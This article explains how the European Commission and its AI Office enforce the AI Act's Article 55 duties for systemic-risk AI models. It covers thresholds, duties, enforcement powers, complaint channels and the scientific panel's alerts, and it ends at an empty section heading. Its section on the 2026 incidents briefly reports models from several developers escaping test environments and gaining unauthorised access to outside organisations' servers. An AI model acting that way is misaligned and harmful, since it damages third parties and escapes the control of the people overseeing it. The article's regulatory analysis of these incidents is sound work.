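# How the European Commission supervises and enforces the EU's duties for AI models with systemic risk

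## What the law asks of the most capable AI models, and who enforces it

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have started to apply in stages since then. Most of the Act concerns AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots or recruitment tools. Chapter V concerns the models inside them, which are trained networks that their makers can put into many products and supply to other companies. Article 55, in that chapter, places four additional duties on the makers of the most capable models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has had the power to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

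### Which models the extra duties cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different systems or applications. The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. Marcelin (2026), in the European Parliament research service briefing *Enforcement of the AI Act*, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models.

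The duties fall on the provider, which is the company or body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules also cover companies outside the EU that make a model available there, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an application.

The Act places general-purpose models that carry systemic risk in a stricter class. A systemic risk is one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products that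 companies build on the model. Help Net Security reported in *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* that the Commission's examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

Under Article 51, an AI model is classed as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make this decision on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises on the Act.

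The law also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, according to the second paragraph of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication. A chip that performs 10^15 of them a second would take about 317 years to reach the threshold, and ten thousand such chips running without a pause would take less than twelve days.

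Training computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, but a developer can count it and usually estimate the total before training begins, when the model's abilities cannot yet be tested. Better methods achieve the same abilities with less computation, so Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary, for reasons such as algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware. A provider can also contest the presumption. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's July 2025 guidelines require the provider to demonstrate from the model's capabilities that the model does not present systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

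Article 52(1), in the text given in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at the latest two weeks after the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities or "it becomes known that it will be met". Notification can therefore fall due while the model is still in training, because a company that has planned a training run of more than 10^25 operations knows in advance that it will pass that threshold. If the Commission discovers a systemic-risk model that nobody has reported, it can still designate it as one.

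### The four duties

Article 55(1) sets out what the provider of a systemic-risk model must do:

1. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of it.
2. The provider must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level that may stem from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
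3. The provider must track and document serious incidents, and must report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office without undue delay and, as appropriate, to national authorities.
4. The provider must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

These duties add to those that Article 53 places on providers of general-purpose models in general, which are mainly to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

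The timing of the Article 55 duties is partly a matter of interpretation. The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs of its preamble, explain the articles but create no duties of their own. *Recital 114* calls for providers to evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market" and to assess and mitigate risk continuously, so testing once at release is not enough.

Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity and "state of the art" evaluation but sets no measurable threshold for either, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a given company complies. The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers a more detailed way to show that they meet their duties, and most of the relevant providers have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Signing creates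 no legal presumption that a provider complies. A provider that neither follows the Code nor meets a European harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

### Why the Commission enforces these duties, and not national authorities

National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems. Each of the 27 member states has to designate a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Another national body, the notifying authority, approves the organisations that assess high-risk systems before sale.

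Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", which covers AI models (the full wording is in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*). A French or German regulator therefore cannot fine a provider for breaching Article 55, but it can ask the Commission to use its powers where that is necessary and proportionate to help with the regulator's own tasks under the Act.

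The European Commission enforces these duties to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise and synergies at Union level", according to *Recital 162*. The practical reasons are easy to infer. A provider usually offers the same model across the whole EU, and few people can test such a model for risks like its usefulness in a cyberattack. Under national enforcement, 27 authorities would each have to find such experts, and could reach 27 different conclusions about the same model.

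The start of national supervision gives that argument some support. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities and single points of contact, but Marcelin found only eight contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026. The count measures administrative readiness, not technical skill, and a country can have a working regulator before it appears on the list. Still, a system that relied on all 27 member states would have begun with large gaps. Marcelin also reports researchers' concern that the Act as a whole remains mostly decentralised, which could make enforcement uneven across the EU.

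A drawback of central enforcement is that if the Commission decides not to pursue a breach of Article 55, no national regulator can open a case in its place. By contrast, national authorities enforce the EU's data protection law, and they have to cooperate on cross-border cases.

### The Commission and its AI Office

The Commission enforces the rules for AI models through the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and not a separate agency. Article 3(47) defines the AI Office as the Commission's "function" of contributing to the implementation, monitoring and supervision of the Act, and adds that references to the AI Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". Article 88 requires the Commission to entrust the AI Office with supervising models. Many summaries name the AI Office as the enforcer, and Marcelin gives it "sole authority" over the rules for models. This is a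 fair description of who does the work, but it is legally imprecise. The law firm Wilson Sonsini is more exact in saying that the Commission acts "through" the AI Office.

The Act names the AI Office at some steps and the Commission at others. Providers send incident reports to the AI Office and notify the Commission of new systemic-risk models. The AI Office monitors compliance, receives qualified alerts, may open a structured dialogue with a provider before any formal demand, and may test a model. The Commission designates models, issues formal requests for information or access, requires corrective measures and imposes fines. The Commission generally makes the decisions that bind a company, so a provider that challenges one in court is in dispute with the Commission.

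### Three dates

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, and providers that have placed a new model on the EU market since then have had to comply from the start. The Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, on 2 August 2026. Until then, the Article 55 duties were binding, but no regulator could compel providers to follow them. The AI Office spent that year receiving information from providers and holding what it calls technical compliance dialogues.

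The third date is 2 August 2027, the deadline under Article 111(3) for providers to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The grace period depends on when each model was first offered in the EU, so a provider has two years' grace for a model it first offered there in July 2025 but none for one it first offered that September. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to work out the timetable for each model and document their reasoning.

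### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The EU amended the Act six days before the enforcement powers began. The amending law, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case noted in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Its best-known effect was to delay the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027 and, for systems in certain regulated products, to 2 August 2028.

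That delay does not apply to the duties for models. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) rewrites points (a) and (c) of Article 113, the article on dates, and adds a point (d). It does not change point (b), which started the Chapter V duties in August 2025, or the general date of 2 August 2026. The legislators postponed the other dates because technical standards and national authorities were late, and both reasons concerned high-risk systems. The regulation also leaves unchanged Articles 51 to 55, which classify models and set the duties, and Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which set out the Commission's powers over models.

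The larger change for the AI Office is in Article 75 and concerns AI systems. The original wording, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), gave the AI Office powers to monitor and supervise an AI system when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. The new version makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for such systems. It also extends the rule to different providers within the same undertaking, so that a group cannot change supervisor by having one subsidiary train the model and another sell the chatbot. The AI Office is now also responsible for AI systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines, as designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

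The same-provider rule has exceptions. National authorities still supervise AI systems related to products under the EU safety laws that the Act lists, systems for critical infrastructure and for the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide. They also supervise the ordinary case, where one company builds its product on another company's model, unless the product is part of a very large platform or search engine. If a national authority suspects a breach in a system that the AI Office now supervises, it can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office must say within four months whether it will.

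The Commission's wider role came with stronger powers, but only over the AI systems covered by Article 75(1). New Articles 75a to 75d allow officials to enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and seal its rooms. They also provide for periodic penalty payments of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day that a company fails to comply. The articles on models contain no equivalent powers. A company that makes both a chatbot and the model behind it now has a single supervisor for both, but that supervisor can search its offices only in an inspection that concerns the chatbot. The findings might still be used in supervising the model. This is an inference from Article 75a(8), which limits use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole rather than to the case at hand.

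Two smaller amendments do affect the supervision of models. Article 64 now requires adequate resources for the AI Office, subject to the EU's budget procedure. Article 56(6) requires the Commission to publish its assessment of whether a code of practice is adequate, but no longer lets it approve a code through a formal implementing act.

### The powers in outline

The Commission calls the technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases they do not settle. Under Article 91, it can request documents and information from a provider. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model, and the Commission can request access to the model for that purpose. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that the provider take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 allows fines of up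 to 3% of the provider's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

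## Which models the powers reach, including models still in testing

The Commission can use its powers over models only against providers, and a company becomes a provider by placing a model on the EU market. This condition is easy to check for a model that Europeans can already buy or download, but much harder to apply to a model that causes damage while its developer is still testing it, as happened several times in 2026.

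### Placing a model on the market

Article 3(9) defines placing a model on the market as making it available on the EU market for the first time. Article 3(10), as quoted in Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, defines making available as supplying the model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A free chatbot can therefore trigger the duties. Because only the first supply counts, each model has a single date of market placement.

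The Commission's 2025 guidelines count selling a model through an API as placing it on the market, even though the customer never receives a copy. An API is a programming interface that lets customers send requests to a model on the company's own computers. The law firm Freshfields lists the guidelines' other examples, which include software libraries, public repositories and copies on a customer's own machines.

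A company that keeps its model to itself and offers only a product containing it, such as a chatbot, is still subject to the model duties. Recital 97 treats this as placing the model on the market, and Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* points out that the company is then the provider of both the model and the system.

The rules are less certain to apply when a model reaches the EU only through another company's product. Suppose an American developer licenses its model only to a Canadian company, which builds it into a translation app and sells the app in France. The Future of Life Institute thinks Chapter V could still apply to the developer, because Recital 97 extends the model rules to models that form part of an AI system, but says this has yet to be confirmed in practice. Weil advises American providers who want to stay outside the Act to exclude EU use in their contracts. The largest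 developers sell in the EU directly, so the question matters to them mainly for models they hold back from Europe and license elsewhere.

### Providers outside the EU

The Act covers foreign providers that place a model on the EU market, but harm inside the EU does not by itself bring a model under Chapter V. Article 2(1)(c), as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 2*, extends the Act to companies abroad when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems, but it contains no equivalent rule for models. If a model running in Texas broke into a server in Paris, the break-in alone would not make its developer subject to Article 55.

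A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before it places a model on the market. Article 54, reproduced in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires the representative to keep the technical documentation for ten years and to answer reasoned requests from the AI Office. The AI Office can address the representative as well as or instead of the provider. A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaching its duties must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. Providers of open-source models do not need a representative unless their models carry systemic risk.

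The arrangement gives officials somebody inside the EU to deal with. The duties under Article 55 remain the provider's own.

### The incidents of 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a public collection of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 21 September, Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission had acknowledged that OpenAI had not filed a required report on the incident.

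In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and reached the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. OpenAI disclosed the incident that month, informed the AI Office and published a technical report on 26 August.

Constantin (2026) recounts in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The incident was public by August, when the Commission first used its new powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission did so only weeks after the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures.

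On 18 September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

How the AI Act applies to the Hugging Face incident depends largely on which models were involved and whether their developers had already released them. OpenAI stated in its technical report that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" in the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) takes this passage as a starting point. A Chinese legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), adds that OpenAI never intended to release that model.

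### The lifecycle reading

The Commission told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and mitigate systemic risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model". In its view, the lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from a lot of data. It ends when the provider retires the model.

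The main support for this reading is Article 55, which requires providers to address systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its placing on the market and use. That duty would achieve little against development risks if it began only after development ended. Article 52 also supports this reading. Its notification duty can fall due during training, so the legislators evidently expected the Commission to learn about some models before they were placed on the market.

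*Recital 97* adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". The Code of Practice also calls for measures throughout a model's lifecycle, expressly including development before the model is placed on the market. But the Code is voluntary and cannot widen the law it helps companies follow.

These provisions mostly describe what a provider must do and for how long, but they do not clearly make a company the provider of a model it has not offered to anyone. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, separates the question of what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers from the question of whether the Act covers an internal model at all. The Commission's statement answers the first question, but OpenAI's internal research model also raises the second.

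### The product-law reading

Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, described the AI Act to Soares as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product enters the market. Lawyers who hold that testing lies outside the Act can make their case from its articles alone:

1. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to those who place general-purpose models on the market. For AI systems it adds a second trigger, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use. It does not add that trigger for models.
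2. Article 3(3) defines the provider of a model as somebody who develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market.
3. Article 3(63) excludes from the definition of a general-purpose AI model those that developers use for research, development or prototyping before market placement.
4. Article 2(8) takes "any research, testing or development activity" before market placement or putting into service outside the Act altogether.

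If this is right, the model that escaped is not legally a general-purpose AI model, its developer is not its provider, and the Act does not regulate the test. Any one of these conclusions would defeat a case under Article 55.

The word "always" in Recital 97 is a weaker answer than it looks. The sentence before it exempts models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. "Always" most naturally means that systemic-risk models do not get that exemption. The sentence after it repeats the exclusion for research and development before a model is placed on the market. In any case, a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, as Pistillo notes, citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

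The Commission has a better textual argument in the last sentence of Article 2(8), under which the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". In the text given by AGORA, Article 3(57) defines this as a temporary test of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check whether the system conforms to the Act. A planned product trial fits that definition, but a model's accidental escape onto another company's live servers does not fit it easily, even though the conditions there are real. A test in which the developer deliberately gives a model access to the open internet falls somewhere between the two.

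Even if the Commission won this point, the first three steps of the argument against it would still hold, because testing a model in the real world is not the same as placing it on the market.

### When staff already use the model

Developers often use a model within the company before they release it. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and wrote before the incidents, argues that internal use can bring a model under the Act.

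On this argument, a model with no outside customers would still count as placed on the market because of the system it runs in. To make a model useful to its staff, a developer usually builds it into something like a coding agent, with tools and permissions. Under Article 3(11), supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service. Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into its own system and put that system into service. Andrš similarly warns that companies cannot assume that what they keep in-house is out of scope.

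This reading avoids the odd result that the Act could reach an internal system that runs on a narrow, fairly weak model but miss one that runs on the most capable model in the world. However, the reading's last step depends on a recital, while Article 2(1)(a) conspicuously leaves putting into service out of the rule for models. What "in the Union" requires is also unclear. A developer whose only users are in San Francisco has a good defence, but that defence is much weaker if it gives the same tool to engineers in Dublin.

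The Commission's guidelines also bring some internally used models under the Act, but on narrower grounds. They count internal use as market placement when the process is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. Weil therefore concludes that the Act generally does not cover a model in purely internal use, subject to those two exceptions. A laboratory that relies on an unreleased model to write the code of its commercial products might well meet the first condition.

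The developer could still invoke Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and put into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo reads Article 2(6) as covering research done with a model, and Article 2(8) as covering research done on a model before it enters use. The Act contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research but defines neither, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH separates small-scale laboratory work under controlled conditions from work that develops a product or scales up its production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it, but not a model that improves the company's own training methods.

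The analogy is helpful but doesn't settle the question. REACH limits scientific research to less than one tonne of a substance a year. There is no obvious equivalent for a model, and some pure science, such as the particle collider at CERN, is enormous. The EU's data protection law also counts privately funded research and technological development as scientific research, and a company defending an internal model would surely cite it. Still, "sole purpose" is a strict condition, and few frontier developers could claim that science is their only reason for building a model.

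### Three models, two readings

Suppose a company trains a model from scratch, has released no related model and does not plan to release this one. The model escapes during a test. On the product-law reading, Chapter V does not apply. The lifecycle reading is also hard to apply, because a model that nobody ever places on the market has no provider to bear the duties. The Commission would have a better case if the company intended to release the model later, since it could argue that the duties had already begun. Designating the model as carrying systemic risk would not settle the matter because, as Huxiu observes, it would remain open whether the duties covered tests before market placement. The Commission's most promising argument would be that staff in the EU were already using the model. OpenAI's internal research model may be like the one in this example, unless OpenAI derived it from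 a model it already sells.

The most contestable case is an unreleased successor to a model on sale in the EU, because the answer depends on what counts as the same model. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with a large pre-training run. A successor made by further training the released model would therefore seem to belong to a lifecycle that already includes a market placement, while a successor with its own pre-training run would start a new one. Huxiu notes that developers rarely build frontier models from scratch and mostly upgrade existing ones, so the Commission's powers could cover many unreleased models.

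Lawyers on the other side can argue that Article 2(8) exempts work on each new model until it enters the market. But if every upgrade counts as a new model, a developer can do its riskiest work outside the Act by calling the result the next version. Under the opposing view, that no upgrade is a new model, the provider owes the full set of duties even for experiments it may abandon within a week.

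A court could take a middle course, under which the duties bind the provider only on release but also cover the development period. At release, the provider would have to show that it had evaluated the model and reduced its risks while building it. This fits the Act's call for evaluation before market placement and still gives the research exemption some effect. But the Commission could act on careless testing only after release, and not at all if the developer never released the model. Incident reporting would be weakened most, because the provider must report "without undue delay" but would have no duty to report until release, which might be several months after the incident.

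Under both readings, the duties apply to a released model that the company tests internally. The exclusions in Articles 2(8) and 3(63) end once a model is placed on the market. The exclusion in Article 2(6) does not apply, because a company that sells a model did not build it solely for scientific research. The Commission can therefore use its powers over the model, including, as a last resort, the power to have it removed from the market.

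According to Huxiu, OpenAI reported that its models had been running with reduced safeguards. The developer could argue that this made the version under test a different model. That defence looks weak, since switching off safeguards does not involve a new pre-training run. Evaluators also need to know what a model can do without its safeguards, so it would be strange if the duty to evaluate stopped applying when they tested for this.

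### What a court would have to decide

Gori told Soares that experts do not yet agree on how the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models. If a provider challenged a Commission decision, the EU courts would first have to decide whether "provider" describes a company in general or its relationship to one particular model. OpenAI is certainly the provider of the models it sells in Europe, but it is unclear whether it is also the provider of its unreleased models. The definition refers to a developer that develops a model and places "it" on the market, which suggests that a company can be the provider of one model and not another.

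The judges would also have to decide when the research exclusion ends. It could end when the developer chooses to release the model, when staff in the EU start to use it, or only when the first customer gets access. For a successor, they would need a test for whether further training produces a new model.

EU courts consider a law's context and purpose as well as its wording. The wording mostly favours the developers, as does the principle that a penalty needs a clear legal basis. But the purpose favours the Commission, because a law against systemic risk would have a large gap if it did not cover the most capable models until their release. California's SB 53, a 2025 state law, expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from the internal use of their frontier models. The AI Act has no such express requirement, but this helps the developers only a little, because the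 EU adopted the Act a year earlier, when the issue had received less attention.

Depending on the facts of an incident, judges may not need to answer most of these questions. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The incident involved more than one OpenAI model. If any of them was already on the EU market, Article 55 applied to that model during the test, regardless of the internal research model's status.

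## What can prompt an inquiry: monitoring, complaints and expert alerts

The Commission can look into a model without waiting for a complaint. But a weak evaluation or a poorly guarded server is hard to detect from outside the company, so the Commission may never learn of it unless somebody reports it. Providers' own incident reports are one source. The Act also gives a role to companies that build on a model, national authorities and a panel of scientists, and the AI Office has opened a reporting channel for insiders.

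### The AI Office's own monitoring

Article 89(1) lets the AI Office "take the necessary actions to monitor" whether providers comply with the Act, including whether they adhere to approved codes of practice. The text does not require the AI Office to suspect a breach first (Future of Life Institute, *Article 89*). Under Recital 162, the AI Office should also be able to follow up the results with an investigation.

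Monitoring so far has included the technical compliance dialogues. The Commission planned to continue and "if anything, intensify" these after August 2026, according to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The dialogues depend heavily on what the provider chooses to show. In its guidelines, the Commission also promises "increased trust" to companies that follow a code of practice and says it will focus on whether they keep to the code. The Future of Life Institute concludes that other people's warnings may therefore be important.

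### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89(2) gives downstream providers a right to complain. A downstream provider is a company whose AI system contains a model, such as a firm that sells a legal research tool built on another company's model. The complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and explain why the downstream provider thinks the model provider breached them.

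The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, sets out how to complain. The company signs a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider and emails the form. The channel covers Articles 53 to 55, while the right to complain in Article 89(2) refers more broadly to an infringement of the Act. The difference could matter if a company suspects that its supplier never notified the Commission of a systemic-risk model. The duty to notify is in Article 52, which is outside the channel but seems to fall within the right to complain.

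Complaining also carries a commercial risk, which gives a start-up that depends on one supplier good reason not to do it. The complainant must give its name, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the model provider can get access to the file when it exercises its rights of defence. The Commission keeps the personal data for ten years after closing the case.

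The Future of Life Institute considers downstream providers uniquely placed to help, because they receive technical documentation and know the model better than most people. This is persuasive for complaints about missing documentation but less so for the Article 55 duties, since a customer cannot normally see how its supplier tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, or how well the supplier protects its servers. Neither Article 89 nor the Commission's page sets a deadline for dealing with a complaint.

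### Requests from national authorities

Under Article 88(2), quoted by activeMind.legal, a national regulator can ask the Commission to use its powers over a model's provider, but the Commission decides whether to do so. For example, a regulator investigating a recruitment tool that rejects older applicants might make this request if it suspects that the underlying model is at fault.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Article 75(3) requires the AI Office to supply information about a model if a regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk system without it. Regulators will probably have little reason to use this provision before December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus delayed the main high-risk requirements until at least then.

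Some countries were also slow to name the authorities that would make such requests. Marcelin counted only eight national contact points in March 2026. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists eight, three of which are awaiting final national adoption, and has no entry for France or Germany.

### Whistleblowers

Employees are more likely than customers or regulators to know that a company skipped a test or ignored a result. The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool to employees at the end of November 2025, well before its enforcement powers began (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can also use it.

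Whistleblowers can remain anonymous, unlike people who use the AI Office's complaint channels. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can attach documents, write in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox without giving their names.

Legal protection against retaliation under the EU's Whistleblower Directive began only on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Before then, anonymity was the main safeguard. It may remain so for many of the people who know most, because the largest developers employ much of their research staff in the United States, where an engineer could find it hard to rely on an EU directive in a dispute with an American employer.

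### Can an individual complain about a model?

The Act gives individuals no express right to complain to the Commission about a model. They can use the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* to report AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not infringements of Articles 53 to 55. A user can therefore complain that a chatbot hides that it is a machine, but not that its maker failed to assess whether the underlying model manipulates people.

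The same gap affects the victims of an incident. OpenAI's models reached RubyGems, a software collection, in May 2026, but this did not make the RubyGems operators downstream providers. Unless they also build an AI system on a model, they have no formal channel for a complaint under Article 55.

The Future of Life Institute suggests a workaround through Article 85, which allows "any natural or legal person" with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act to complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority". The article's wording after the Digital Omnibus, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, does not limit complaints to AI systems. The authority must take the complaint into account in its market surveillance, and could then ask the Commission to act under Article 88(2).

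This argument depends partly on the word "relevant". If it means the authority responsible for the subject of the complaint, no national authority is relevant to a complaint about a model, because none supervises models. The Future of Life Institute thinks it could instead mean the authority in the complainant's own country, but acknowledges that this is unconfirmed in practice. The European Commission's *Recital 170* repeats the phrase without explaining it.

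Even if the complaint is admissible, Article 88(2) allows a national authority to call on the Commission only for help with the authority's own tasks. The Digital Omnibus made this condition harder to meet by moving supervision of most chatbots that run on their maker's own model to the AI Office. If somebody in Madrid complained about the model behind ChatGPT, the Spanish authority would struggle to explain which of its own tasks required the Commission's help. It would have a stronger case if the complaint also concerned a product that a separate company had built on the model.

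An individual can also write to the AI Office, which may investigate on its own initiative, but the AI Act does not oblige the Office to open an inquiry.

### The scientific panel

The scientific panel has the technical knowledge that most complainants lack, and its members do not depend on a model provider for their products. On 1 June 2026, ten months after the Article 55 duties began to apply, the Commission announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) that it had appointed 60 experts to the panel. This is the maximum allowed under the rules that established the panel, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025).

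Panel members serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. According to the European Commission, most work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation.

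At least four-fifths of the experts must be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. Up to twelve experts can therefore come from other countries, and the published list has eleven, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Maarten Herbosch, who together with Hannes Bastians argued that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, is also a member.

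During their term, experts may not work for a provider of AI systems or models, or have a contract with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". They must declare their interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the panel's secretariat publishes the declarations. The AI Office can dismiss an expert who breaks these rules.

The ban on employment covers any company that provides an AI system, not just the large developers. The rule on contracts leaves more room for judgement. It applies to the expert's own contracts, so a researcher could comply while working for an institute that AI companies pay to test their models. Outsiders can check for such ties in the public declarations.

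The panel has closer ties to the Commission. Its members may not take instructions from anyone, as the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) notes, but the AI Office runs the panel's secretariat with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The AI Office has also chosen Alessandro Abate, who is named on the panel's list, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

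Experts receive a fee only for tasks the AI Office requests. They may prepare a warning on their own initiative at any time, but apparently without pay.

### How a qualified alert works

The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out the grounds and contents of a qualified alert, the panel's formal warning about a model, and the panel regulation adds the vote and the deadline:

1. Members prepare the alert. If at least three of them want a hearing with outside stakeholders to gather evidence, the chair may ask the secretariat to organise one.
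2. The panel must have reason to suspect either that a general-purpose model "poses concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or that it meets the conditions in Article 51 for a systemic-risk model.
3. At least a simple majority of the panel's members must support the alert. With 60 members, that means 31.
4. The alert must name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons, along with any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel sends it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.
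5. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or pursue corrective measures. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.
6. If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The secretariat then appoints three panel members to advise the Commission. If the AI Office decides not to act, it closes the alert.

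The first ground covers any general-purpose model, even one below the 10^25 threshold. The second is useful against a provider that has failed to notify its model, and could lead the Commission to designate the model as carrying systemic risk. In both cases the panel needs only "reason to suspect", not proof of a breach.

Winning 31 votes may be harder than meeting that standard, especially because the panel works part-time and has members across Europe and beyond. Its rules of procedure can ease this by allowing a silence procedure, in which members who do not object count as agreeing.

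The two-week limit applies only to the decision on whether to act, and an evaluation or a request for documents could take much longer. The AI Office can also decide not to act. Recital 163 describes alerts as triggering "follow-ups, such as investigations", but Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The panel regulation does not require the AI Office to give reasons when it closes an alert.

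The Commission can open an inquiry without an alert, so the alert procedure is useful mainly because it forces the Commission to decide promptly. Officials would also find it uncomfortable to dismiss a warning that most of their own scientific advisers had endorsed.

### The panel's access to information

Under Article 91(3), the panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, but it cannot demand them itself. The rapporteur, the panel member leading the task, makes the request and needs authorisation from at least one third of the members, or 20 in a panel of 60.

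The rapporteur must show that a refusal would prevent the panel from carrying out the task, and that the request covers no more material than the task needs. The AI Office then has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it refuses, it must give the panel its reasons. It must also report regularly to the AI Board on the requests and its decisions.

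If the provider hands over the documents, only the rapporteur and the task's contributors (normally two) may read them, and only for a limited time. The AI Office can still withhold access if it foresees a risk to data security or confidentiality.

These limits could make an alert harder to pass. Three members might read a provider's internal test results and conclude that its model is dangerous, but they would have to persuade at least 28 colleagues who had not seen the evidence. Members acting on their own initiative may not get such evidence, because only an appointed rapporteur can request it and the Commission controls that appointment. For many alerts, the panel may have to rely on published research, disclosed incidents and its members' own tests.

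### The meeting of 9 October 2026

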